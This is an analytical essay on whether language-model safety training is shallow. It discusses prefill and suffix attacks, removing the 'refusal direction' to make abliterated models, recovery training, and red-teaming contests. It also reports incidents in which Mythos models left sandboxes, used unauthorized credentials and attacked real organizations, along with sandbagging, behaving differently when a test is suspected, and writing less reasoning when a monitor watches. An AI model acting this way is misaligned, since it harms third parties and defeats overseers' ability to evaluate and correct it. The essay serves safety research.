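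The researchers also ran the experiment in reverse, using models without safety training. Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but only 2.1% when the researchers started its answer with "I apologize, but I cannot". The same words cut Gemma's rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. A model with no safety training can therefore look safe if something makes it begin with an apology, and safety training can produce the same effect by teaching the model little more than that opening.

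The chance of a harmful answer is roughly a product:

$$P(\text{harmful answer}) = P(\text{harmful opening}) \times P(\text{harmful continuation} \mid \text{harmful opening})$$

Suppose a model opens harmfully on one in 1,000 direct requests and continues harmfully after 90% of those openings. It will give a harmful answer to about one request in 1,100. A developer could reach the same rate by lowering either probability, but training tends to lower only the first. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for answers it writes itself, so once it nearly always opens with a refusal, it produces hardly any harmful openings from which it could learn to recover. An ordinary test on direct requests measures the product of the two probabilities, while a prefill attack comes closer to measuring the second alone. This is why Kimi K3.1 Pro could score 0.3% on direct requests and 99.4% under a prefill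 attack.

Qi and colleagues found that retraining also weakens a model's safety behavior mostly at the start of the answer. They trained the Llama 2 chatbot on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. After six small updates to its parameters, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9%.

The number of updates it takes to remove refusal is weak evidence about depth without a comparison. Enough training can remove almost any behavior, and that doesn't show the behavior was superficial, just as brain damage can change a kind person's character without showing that the kindness was superficial. A useful comparison would be the number of updates it takes to remove another trained behavior, such as answering in the user's language. If refusal disappears much sooner, it is probably shallower.

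### One direction in the model's activity

A language model computes each token in a series of steps called layers. After each layer, its internal activity is a long list of numbers, which we can picture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Arditi and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction in this space that corresponds to refusing. They took the average activity $h$ on harmful instructions and subtracted the average on harmless ones:

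$$r = \operatorname{mean}\big[h(\text{harmful})\big] - \operatorname{mean}\big[h(\text{harmless})\big]$$

The researchers then removed that direction from the model's activity. If the activity were the point $(3, 4)$ and the direction ran along the first axis, removing it would leave $(0, 4)$. Chat models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions began to give unsafe answers. Adding the direction instead made the models refuse harmless instructions.

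People now call models altered this way "abliterated", and CTC Sentinel discusses them as a terrorism risk. The technique probably helps explain why experts break open-weight models so quickly in timed tests.

Refusal isn't necessarily shallow just because a single direction controls it. A model could evaluate a request carefully and then pass the result through that one direction. It is more worrying that nothing else stopped the harmful answers once the direction was removed, because a model with several independent reasons to refuse should have kept refusing at least some of the requests.

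The later paper *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model lacks an ability. Each kind had its own direction, and the safety-related directions lay closer to each other than to the rest. Removing directions showed that several components of refusal remained, but adding any one direction produced much the same trade-off between refusing more harmful requests and refusing more harmless ones. The paper explains these results by proposing that all the kinds share a core, and that the parts specific to each kind mainly shape the style of the refusal. A single direction is therefore too simple an account of refusal, but one attack on a shared core could still plausibly defeat many kinds of refusal.

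Recognizing harm and refusing also appear to be separate processes. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reviews an experiment by Zhao and colleagues that found one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal in a model's internal activity. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal while the activity still marked the request as harmful. This fits FAR.AI's automated sweep, in which Grok and Gemini labeled requests as harmful and then answered disguised versions of them.

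*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports that refusals weaken when a model has to answer a question about dangerous knowledge with a single letter. The answer format doesn't change how dangerous the question is, so it shouldn't affect a model that refuses because of the danger. One simple explanation is that a one-letter answer leaves no room for the usual apology.

### Attempts to deepen refusals

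If models fail because they never learn to recover from a harmful opening, a developer can train them to do so. Qi and colleagues wrote 256 training examples in which an answer starts harmful and then breaks off into a refusal. The harmful part was up to 100 tokens long in half of the training and was left out in the other half. They mixed these examples with ordinary harmless instructions to keep the model useful. The table gives the share of harmful requests on which each attack succeeded.

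| Attack on Llama 2 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefill, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimized suffix, first request set | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimized suffix, second request set | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Changed sampling settings, first request set | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Changed sampling settings, second request set | 84.3% | 1.0% |

An optimized suffix is a string of tokens that a program searches for and adds to the request. The model's general usefulness fell only slightly.

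The most impressive results are for prefill attacks and one of the sampling settings, but prefill is also the attack that most resembles the training. The test openings were 5 to 40 tokens long, well within the range used in training. The optimized suffixes differed more from the training examples, and they still worked on almost a fifth of requests. Deliberate retraining on harmful examples could still undo the refusals. The gains extended only partly beyond the situation the researchers trained for.

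More recent work reports the same kind of deepening with a different method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) presents training examples in a planned sequence and compares the result with ordinary preference training. Between tokens 20 and 100 of an unsafe answer, the new method suppressed the unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly, averaged across three models, and the models resisted prefill attacks better. The measurements used unsafe answers from the same source as the training data, so they show that the training reached further into the answer, but not that it works on unfamiliar requests or attacks.

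In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), researchers inserted the markers that normally begin the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer and read the model's internal activity at those markers. The activity separated harmful answers from harmless ones, and more clearly the longer the answer had run. Activity at the answer's own words gave a much weaker signal. As with Anthropic's probe, the information about harm was present while the model complied, and the researchers propose using it to trigger a refusal at any point in an answer. That could work well on a closed system, but someone running a downloaded copy could leave the check out, so for an open-weight model it has the same limitation as any outside filter.

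I don't think a refusal at token 50 alone is a sign of deep disposition, because training a model to recover from harmful openings makes those openings familiar to it. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks had already beaten several defenses that trained models on known attacks, so I wouldn't assume that recovery training is immune. A better sign would be a model that recovers from a harmful opening without having trained on one.

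### Refusal at different layers

"Depth" can also refer to the layers a model uses to compute a single token. This third meaning is separate from how far into an answer the safety training reaches and from how widely a disposition holds. Whether a model computes a refusal in its early layers or needs all of them, the refusal might be a reflex triggered by a few words or might hold up in every new situation.

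Najmuldeen and Mousavi (2026), in *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models*, studied models that can stop early to save computing. They took two older models with 32 layers each, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, left the original parameters alone, and added small modules that produce output from layer 15, 18 or 21. Then they ran an optimized-suffix attack against each exit, with 50 harmful requests from each of two benchmarks. For Llama 3, stopping early seemed to make the model much safer:

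| Llama 3 output taken after | Attack success, HarmBench | Attack success, AdvBench | Exam questions (MMLU) | Sentence completion (HellaSwag) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 15 | 4% | 2% | 31% | 52% |
| Layer 18 | 12% | 0% | 61% | 58% |
| Layer 21 | 12% | 12% | 63% | 64% |
| All 32 layers | 28% | 28% | 62% | 79% |

The last two columns suggest a less encouraging explanation. The output from layer 15 scored only slightly above the 25% expected from guessing on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options. Najmuldeen and Mousavi conclude that the early exits' apparent robustness is closely tied to how little ability the model has developed by that point. A system that can barely answer exam questions is unlikely to give a coherent answer to a harmful request, whether or not it is disposed to refuse.

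Missing ability probably isn't the full explanation. At layer 18, Llama 3 answered exam questions as well as the full model, yet attacks succeeded less than half as often. It was still much worse at completing sentences, which may matter more for writing a harmful answer. Missing ability is a weaker explanation for the Llama 2 results. At layer 15, Llama 2 completed sentences about as well as Llama 3 did at layer 21 and had much less knowledge, but attacks succeeded on 36% and 46% of requests on the two benchmarks, three to four times as often. Najmuldeen and Mousavi suggest that whatever the attack exploits is already in place early in Llama 2 and develops later in Llama 3. This reading is tentative because the tests used only 50 requests per benchmark and one kind of attack.

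The study measured only harmful answers, so a clear refusal and a page of nonsense both count as robustness. Testers can avoid this by scoring refusals separately and by giving the model harmless tasks of similar difficulty. If it fails those too, its failure to help with the harmful tasks is not evidence of a safe disposition. The same check would be useful for any small model that looks unusually safe, and for Kimi K3.1 Pro on hacking, because Moonshot left cyberattack material out of its training.

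### What carries over to closed models

Closed models have had similar weaknesses. In February 2025, FAR.AI's *Illusory Safety* reported that retraining could break the safeguards of GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro and an open-weight DeepSeek model. For the three closed models, the testers used the companies' paid retraining services, which restricted the data customers could use. A company that runs such a service can also limit how retraining changes the model. When Qi and colleagues held the first few tokens of each answer near their original probabilities during retraining, training on harmful examples raised Llama 2's rate of harmful answers to only 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without the constraint. The developer of an open-weight model can't impose this constraint on attackers who have their own copy of the parameters.

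Prefill attacks were also possible on some closed models. Qi and colleagues noted in 2024 that Anthropic's interface let users write the start of Claude's answer. A company can stop outsiders from using this attack by removing that option, but the model would still respond to a harmful opening the same way.

All of these closed models are old now, and the current ones differ a lot from each other. Of the four in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro resemble Kimi and DeepSeek, because they refused almost every plain request but complied with disguised ones. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the same attacks. The open-weight results are a reason to question how deep these two models' safety behavior goes, but we can't infer much about its depth from them. Their developers spend far more on safety training than the developers of the open-weight models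 do, and OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra suggest that such training can make the bare model more resistant to several kinds of attack.

The attack success rates for Kimi and DeepSeek therefore aren't good estimates for the best closed models. But direct requests are a weak test of any model, because one that nearly always opens with a refusal will pass, however it would behave after a different opening. Anthropic and OpenAI can run the prefill test on their own bare models, even if their customers can't, using prefills of several lengths and openings they have kept out of training.

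## Red-teaming for misconduct that no user asked for

The people attacking Kimi, DeepSeek and the commercial systems were all trying to get forbidden help, and most bounties pay for getting it. Testers can also give a model legitimate work and look for misconduct that no one requested, such as deceiving the user, cheating on the task or exceeding its permissions. These tests give more direct evidence of the model's disposition, because no attacker has disguised the harm. If a model asked to repair a program uses a password it has no permission to use, clever wording in the request can't explain the failure.

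### OpenAI's public challenge

OpenAI held a large public red-teaming contest for gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model small enough to run on most laptops. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the contest launched with the model on August 5, 2025, and offered $500,000 in prizes. In the contest listing, *Red‑Teaming Challenge*, OpenAI asked for undiscovered vulnerabilities and harmful behaviors. Each team could submit up to five, with a report on each that let others reproduce it, and had to explain how the team found them.

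The contest drew more than 5,900 participants and over 600 entries, according to *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), an announcement by the German research center MCML. A panel with members from OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute judged the entries, and ten winners received $50,000 each.

Some of the best entries were ordinary jailbreaks. The research center's own team reached the top 20 by bypassing safeguards that rely on the model's reasoning. In *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, Durner names as a favorite a project that got the model to disregard its rules about whose instructions come first. Durner's own entry came closer to unprompted misconduct. Durner says in *Kaggle OpenAI Red-Teaming Challenge* that it earned an honorable mention and that the jury praised its work on "evaluation-aware sandbagging", in which a model deliberately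 underperforms when it suspects it is being tested.

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, a university team, spent about 15 hours attacking the same model and found it exceptionally robust to jailbreaks that don't use its parameters. So a model can look very hard to jailbreak and still behave inconsistently when it detects a test.

The contest results don't show how often gpt-oss-20b misbehaves. Weedon (2025) notes in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals* that OpenAI was paying for "novel" vulnerabilities. Entrants therefore had little reason to report a known failure, however common, but could win with a rare one if it was new and reproducible. To measure a rate, testers have to run a fixed set of scenarios and count the failures.

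### From 39% to 3.1%

Anthropic runs an automated audit of this kind on its new models. *Section 4a*, a summary of the system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the audit ran 2,300 sessions across about 1,150 scenarios. An audit of that size would have about a 10% chance of missing a behavior that appears in one session in 1,000, and it would always miss a behavior that appears only in situations outside those scenarios.

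In June 2026, after an audit of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic described the model's level of misaligned behavior as low and similar to that of Opus 4.8. The UK AI Security Institute then gave the model a hacking exercise with real internet access and the usual cyber safeguards switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organizations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into real software, though no real-world harm followed, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

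Nine failures in 43 runs is a rate of 21%, though with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%. This doesn't necessarily mean the audit was wrong, because if one in 100 of its scenarios had resembled the institute's exercise, a 21% failure rate in those would have added only 0.2 percentage points to the audit's overall failure rate.

Anthropic has since reported a large improvement in tests that put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and systems a model can reach. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5.

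Lack of skill is an unlikely reason for the drop, because Anthropic calls Mythos 5.2 its most capable model for cybersecurity. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, the UK AI Security Institute also tested skill by telling models to try to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions. A pre-release Mythos 5.2 without safeguards refused in 64% of runs. When it did try, 45% of its attempts in the weakest sandbox succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. If it refused equally often in every sandbox, that is about 16% of all runs in the weakest one. The 3.1% in Anthropic's test therefore probably reflects Mythos 5.2's tendencies more than its abilities.

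That tendency could still be narrow. After the July incident, Anthropic had good reason to train its models on situations where they might exceed their permissions. Such training could produce the same drop without improving the model's behavior in situations nobody thought to include.

### When a model recognizes the test

The institute's December 2026 findings raise another doubt. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, meaning a test of its conduct. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI's newer models can also often tell when they are in a test, and may then give the answers evaluators expect.

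A falling rate of misconduct can therefore mean better conduct or better recognition of tests. Let $a$ be the share of scenarios that the model takes for a test, $m_{\text{test}}$ its rate of misconduct in those, and $m_{\text{real}}$ its rate in the rest. The tester observes

$$r = a\, m_{\text{test}} + (1-a)\, m_{\text{real}}$$

For ordinary use, $m_{\text{real}}$ matters most. In the worst case, the model never misbehaves when it recognizes a test, so $m_{\text{test}}$ is zero and $m_{\text{real}} = r/(1-a)$. With the observed 3.1%, that gives:

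| Share of scenarios taken for a test | Misconduct in the remaining scenarios |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.1% |
| 43% | 5.4% |
| 80% | 16% |
| 92% | 39% |
| 96% | 78% |

If Mythos 5.2 recognized 92% of the tests, it would behave no better than Mythos 5 in situations it took for real. If Mythos 5 also recognized some of the tests, its misconduct rate in the rest would be above 39%, and Mythos 5.2 would still behave better. The institute's figure for recognition is 96%, so test recognition could in principle account for the whole improvement.

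This is probably too pessimistic. A model can consider that it might be in a test without concluding that it is, and even if it does conclude that, it may not act differently. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a more useful figure from the system card. Anthropic used an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity, and a judge scored how much test awareness had shaped a concrete choice. The score passed the threshold in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

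If the 43% also held in the sandbox test, the misconduct rate in the remaining scenarios would be at most 5.4%, about a seventh of Mythos 5's rate, so most of the improvement would be real. But the audit used different scenarios, and an obviously weak sandbox may be more likely than most to make a model suspect a test. cheema mainly objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, test awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behavior.

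XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute both studied the incident and found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. They disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognized that they were being evaluated.

Testers could find out by running the same scenarios with more realistic data and tool responses to make the model less suspicious, since inconsistencies can give a test away. Misconduct that stayed at 3% as suspicion fell would mean the model's conduct had improved, while a rise back toward 39% would mean that much of the drop came from the model recognizing tests. Comparing runs in which the model suspected a test with runs in which it didn't would be easier but less reliable, because the model was suspicious in 96% of runs and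 the other 4% may be unusual in other ways.

A developer could also use steering to weaken the internal signal of test awareness and then measure misconduct again. It would need to steer an unrelated signal just as strongly for comparison, because any steering can disturb a model's behavior.

A model's written reasoning is a less dependable guide to whether it suspects a test. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models were limited to problems that would take about 6 minutes. A model that can do this much unwritten reasoning could presumably also recognize a test without mentioning it. OpenAI has found that its agents write noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor is watching, so a drop in written suspicions wouldn't show that a model had become less suspicious.

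Misconduct can also be found in records of ordinary work, without a staged test. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found problem actions in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it checked. Anthropic says these were attempts to finish the user's task and that it found no sandbagging or long-term deception. That rate includes only what the monitor caught, and it isn't comparable with the 3.1% because most ordinary tasks offer no tempting shortcut. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), the technical report behind the institute's findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude that many of the properties that let monitors catch misconduct are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

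### When suspicion makes conduct worse

A model can also misbehave more when it suspects a test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the July exercise in simulation for the UK AI Security Institute. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. A model that believes its victims are fictional may do things it would not do to real people, and its test results would then overstate how badly it behaves in ordinary use.

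That excuse covers only some of the behavior. Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when the researchers asked it directly, that real people would be harmed. The researchers found similar but less prominent problems in other companies' models.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misconduct as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, because a model can be wrong about what is simulated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which evaluators told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Claude gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems.

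Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found no other incidents as severe. Its earlier search of roughly 141,000 transcripts had missed a set containing one of the four incidents. The wider search is good evidence that such incidents were rare in Anthropic's records. But a rate of four in 481 million is weak evidence of how likely the model is to misbehave when it can, because most of those transcripts probably gave it no opportunity to do anything comparable.

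When a model suspects it is being tested, bad behavior is more informative than good behavior, particularly if the model has said that the harm would be real. Even a model with shallow safety behavior would have a reason to behave well if it thought it was being graded, so good behavior hardly distinguishes it from a model with a deep disposition toward safety.

### Low risk and limited ability

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment is unlikely. Some of its claims are about what the models can do, such as that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Others are about what the models are disposed to do, such as that severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to the company is very unlikely. Still others are about whether safeguards would limit the damage.

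To the extent that the risk is low because the models' abilities are limited, the low risk is not evidence that their safety behavior is deep, and it may not stay low. The institute's December results on undetected escapes and unwritten reasoning show covert abilities growing in models released after July. Anthropic lists among its report's limitations that the models may have stronger covert capabilities and more evaluation awareness than it believes.

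Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with Anthropic that the risk remains low for Mythos 5.2 for now.

### Whether models that resist jailbreaks behave better

If one general disposition against harm produced both kinds of behavior, models that are harder to jailbreak should also behave better when nobody is attacking them. Claude Mythos Preview fits this prediction. *Overview*, a summary of its system card, says that its resistance to misuse more than doubled while its rate of destructive actions fell to 0.8%, from 25% two generations earlier. But Anthropic was working on both problems, so the two improvements could have separate causes.

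Later models seem to fit this pattern less well. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5, yet Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model, went outside its sandbox in 39% of Anthropic's scenarios. Anthropic found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1, but an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox to read files it wasn't supposed to reach. The jailbreak results are for guarded systems, while the misconduct results are for models with fewer safeguards, so these cases don't refute a link between jailbreak resistance and misconduct in the bare model. They do mean that a product's good record against jailbreaks is a poor guide to how the model behind it will act on its own.

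None of these results compares the two across a range of bare models. That would take many models. To be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, a correlation would have to exceed 0.95 with four models, but only 0.44 with 20. Even a strong correlation might only show that careful companies work on both problems.

An experiment on one model would avoid this difficulty. A developer could train one copy to resist jailbreaks, leave another unchanged, and give both the same legitimate tasks with opportunities to cheat or exceed their permissions. The tasks would have to be realistic enough that both copies were equally likely to treat them as tests. If the jailbreak training also reduced misconduct, resisting jailbreaks and avoiding misconduct would probably share a cause, which would be better evidence of a general disposition than either result alone.

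## Arguments over what a jailbreak says about a model's values

People who agree on how often jailbreaks succeed can still disagree about what those successes show about a model's values. *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that models have failed to learn even one of the simplest human values.

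A model is inner misaligned if its developer rewarded the right behavior in training but the model learned something else, which produced the same behavior until conditions changed. (Rewarding the wrong behavior would be a failure of outer alignment.) Alignment by default is the view that inner misalignment shouldn't be much of a problem, because human values appear throughout the text models learn from and a capable enough learner should pick them up.

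### A simple rule that models break

The post's author tests this view on clear cases of one rule, that you shouldn't help people do things that will foreseeably cause serious harm. One such case is a request for a nerve agent recipe. Nobody rating a model's answers would have marked such a recipe as good, so the training signal was correct. The rule is also simple and common in the training data, and developers reinforce it heavily and have strong commercial and legal reasons to get it right. If alignment by default works anywhere, it should work for this rule. Yet people have jailbroken one model after another by changing a request's language, tense or file format, which wouldn't confuse a person who understood the rule.

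The argument assumes that the models recognize the harm. The harm ratings from Timm and colleagues' sweep support this, at least for plain requests. The team asked whether a responsible AI assistant should refuse each request, so a model that answered yes was endorsing the rule, not just spotting a dangerous topic. Filters may have produced some of the ratings, but probably not Gemini 3.1 Pro's ratings on explosives and hacking, because Google's systems let every plain request in those domains through to the model. The team still found universal jailbreaks for Gemini in both domains.

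A jailbreak might work because the model misses the harm in a disguised request, even if it would recognize the harm in a plain version. The LessWrong post describes jailbreaks that instead suppress refusal while the model still recognizes the harm. *HARC* (2026) finds that recognition and refusal diverge mostly in the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B, with a similar structure in five model families.

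The premise about developers' efforts holds better for some companies than for others. *Stop posting prompt injections on Twitter and calling it "misalignment"*, a post from the early days of ChatGPT, guessed that OpenAI didn't seriously care whether determined users could trick its chatbot, as long as it behaved in normal use. That guess no longer fits, because OpenAI has since spent hundreds of thousands of hours of chip time searching for jailbreaks of a single model. But the UK AI Security Institute attributes the differences between companies mainly to effort. If a developer made little effort, an easy jailbreak of its model is weaker evidence that the rule is hard to teach.

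The LessWrong post also begins with a stronger definition of inner misalignment than its evidence supports. At first, the term means that a model may be pursuing a different objective from the intended one. By the end, it means that the model has learned narrow proxies for the rule, which are cues that usually accompany harmful requests in training. A model that refuses only when it detects those cues has failed to learn the rule, but it needn't have an objective that conflicts with the rule. Jailbreaks are good evidence of narrow proxies, which would make a model's refusals shallow, but much weaker evidence of a conflicting objective.

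### Good values and bad information

An agent with good values can still do harm if someone deceives it. A commenter on the LessWrong post gives the example of *Ender's Game*, a novel in which a boy destroys an alien planet because adults told him the attack was a simulation. In the detective example, a reader might tell the chatbot that they finished the book years ago and have forgotten the ending. If that were true, naming the culprit wouldn't spoil anything. A chatbot that accepts this claim and answers is gullible, but its rule about spoilers may be intact.

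Another comment says that a significant number of real jailbreaks work by inventing circumstances in which helping would be right. The commenter takes the success of these jailbreaks as a sign that models have learned a moral system, since a moral excuse should not affect a model without one.

According to the same comment, rewording a carefully tuned jailbreak generally makes it much less effective. This counts against the interpretation, because an excuse that persuaded the model on moral grounds should work about as well when reworded. A jailbreak that depends on exact wording is probably exploiting something narrower than moral judgment.

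Millière considers the same objection and points out that some attacks work without making the model believe anything false. A student who asks for one side of a practice debate may be telling the truth, and the model still has to weigh the student's needs against the harm of writing hateful arguments. When the story is absurd, models can usually recognize this if asked directly, so a lack of knowledge about the world doesn't explain why they fall for it.

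Con artists exploit similar conflicts in people, for example by posing as a colleague who urgently needs access to protected files. Millière argues that people resist better because they can stop and think about what would happen if they refused, and whether they could help in some other way. They do this less well when they are tired, stressed or short of time. So people and models differ only in degree, but he thinks the difference is large.

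He also found cases in which DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, raised a safety concern in its written reasoning but still produced the harmful content. In another case, R1 refused in its final answer, but its visible reasoning already contained the information. Deception alone doesn't explain these failures well, because the model had raised the relevant concern. Newer models may act on such concerns more reliably.

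Deception can explain jailbreaks that rely on a false story that would justify helping if true. It may also explain some disguised requests, if the disguise hides the harm. It can't explain why a model would comply when the request is put in a different tense, a string of meaningless characters is added, or someone else writes the start of the model's answer, since none of these gives the model a false reason to help.

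### Several characters in one model

A language model can write as many different characters, and safety training teaches it to answer by default as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Some jailbreaks get it to answer as another character. A commenter on the LessWrong post argues that in these cases the assistant is still aligned but is not the one answering. In the commenter's view, only characters can be aligned or misaligned, so asking whether the whole model is aligned is like asking whether the human race is left-handed.

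This could explain jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character without rules, and those that gradually draw it out of its usual character through a long conversation or many examples of bad behavior. The commenter accepts that many other jailbreaks work without any apparent change of character.

Andreoletti replies that the safety of the model as a whole is what matters. Alignment by default is true only if it is easy to train an aligned character and easy to make that character so dominant that realistic attacks can't displace it. Andreoletti considers jailbreaks strong evidence against the second claim and weak evidence against the first. The commenter agrees about the second but says researchers are making progress on stabilizing the default character.

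Andreoletti's answer seems right about how deep a model's safety behavior goes. If a user can remove the tendency to refuse by asking the model to play a different character, the tendency doesn't hold in unfamiliar situations, however good the original character was. The commenter's distinction is still useful to a developer, because a model that fails this way needs a more stable default character, and teaching the assistant more about harm might not help.

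### What Wolf and colleagues proved

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turn the idea of several characters into mathematics. They treat a model $P$ as a mixture of a badly behaved component $P_-$ and a well-behaved component $P_+$:

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+$$

Here $\alpha$ is the weight of the bad component before anyone enters a prompt. Every sentence has a score from −1 for very bad behavior to +1 for very good. The main theorem rests on three assumptions:

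- The weight $\alpha$ is greater than zero, though it can be tiny.
- The bad component's average score is no higher than some negative number $\gamma$, whatever the prompt.
- The two components remain distinguishable. However much text the bad component has already written, its next sentence is likelier under $P_-$ than under $P_+$, and the logarithm of that ratio averages more than $\beta$.

An attacker can then enter text like that which the bad component produces. By Bayes' rule, each sentence typically multiplies the odds in favor of the bad component by at least $e^\beta$. Suppose $\alpha$ is one in 100 million and each sentence multiplies the odds by $e^5$, or about 148. The bad component's weight rises to about 3% after three sentences, 83% after four and 99.9% after five.

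The theorem states that for any $\epsilon$ above zero, some prompt will bring the model's average score below $\gamma + \epsilon$. The number of sentences this takes is at most about

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

A commenter on the LessWrong post overstated this result, describing it as proof that a suitable prompt can bring the chance of any possible behavior arbitrarily close to one, then retracted the claim after rereading the paper. The paper's result is that the weight of the bad component approaches one, but that component may not misbehave every time.

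In the detective example, suppose a reply scores −1 if it names the culprit and +1 if it doesn't. If the bad component names the culprit 60% of the time, its average score is −0.2. The theorem guarantees that some prompt raises the chance of a spoiler to about 60%, but not that one raises it to 99%. Because $\gamma$ only has to be negative, the theorem in general guarantees only a chance above 50% in a two-outcome case like this.

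A nonzero chance of bad behavior isn't enough for the theorem to apply, either. A chatbot might name the culprit in one reply per million, at random, whatever the prompt. It would have no component that keeps misbehaving, so it wouldn't meet the theorem's assumptions, and no prompt could raise the chance.

Wolf and colleagues couldn't extract an actual bad component from a model, so they made a substitute by training a copy of Llama 2 13B to show the negative side of traits such as agreeableness. The ordinary chat model began to behave like this copy after reading about three sentences of its text. The experiment supports the proposed mechanism, but only for personality traits in an old model. Those traits may be much easier to change than refusals to help with weapons.

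The formula implies that a low failure rate in ordinary use protects little against a deliberate attacker. Cutting $\alpha$ to a tenth adds only $2.3/\beta$ sentences to the guaranteed prompt, or less than half a sentence if $\beta$ is 5. Safety training may even help the attacker in one respect. The researchers conjecture that it made bad behavior rarer but easier to single out, since the estimated $\beta$ was about five times as high for the chat model as for the model before safety training.

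The theorem concerns whether a prompt exists, so it can't be used to estimate how long an attacker would need to find one. It also applies most directly to a model without added safeguards. Wolf and colleagues analyzed one safeguard, which generates $n$ replies and shows the user the best-behaved one. With it, the prompt guaranteed to exist is longer by $\log n / \beta$, or about one sentence for 100 replies if $\beta$ is 5. That result doesn't cover a classifier that can block every reply.

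### Every lock has a key

If a successful attack exists for nearly every model, its existence is weak evidence about any particular model's values. In an extreme example from a comment on *eliciting bad contexts*, someone who controls the list of numbers representing a single position in the input can dictate about 124 tokens of output with a 50% success rate. Ordinary text gives an attacker less control, but the commenter thinks enough searching would still work. If a single bad input were enough to count a model as inner misaligned, every model would count as inner misaligned.

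A commenter on the LessWrong post compares jailbreaks to passwords. An encrypted file always has an input that opens it, but the encryption is still good if that input is too hard to find. A commenter on *Stop posting prompt injections on Twitter and calling it "misalignment"* applies similar reasoning to people. We wouldn't call a grandmother violent if she hit people only when drugged, but we would call someone violent if they attacked people over mild insults.

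This comparison shifts the question from whether a jailbreak exists to how much work it takes to find one. It is a good defense of a model that fails only on optimized strings or heavily tuned wording, but a poor one of Grok 4.5. About one in 16 of FAR.AI's random variants was a universal jailbreak for that model, while a random guess at a four-digit PIN succeeds once in 10,000 tries. Kimi K3.1 Pro is an even clearer case, because the same short text worked on almost every request.

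A high cost doesn't prove that the model has learned the rule, however, because a classifier may account for it.

### Who is in control

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue in their 2023 essay "AI is easy to control" that a jailbreak is itself a method of control, so jailbreaks don't show that AI is hard to control. A developer trains the model to behave one way, and a user then writes a prompt that makes it behave another way. In both cases a person is controlling the model, and the model isn't pursuing goals of its own. The post on prompt injections similarly calls jailbreaks techniques for misuse, not examples of misalignment.

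Sam Marks disagreed in a comment on *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (Byrnes, 2023). The developer wanted the model to follow certain rules whatever anyone typed. Marks argued that if a little pressure from a user can break those rules, the user has aligned the model but the developer has failed to.

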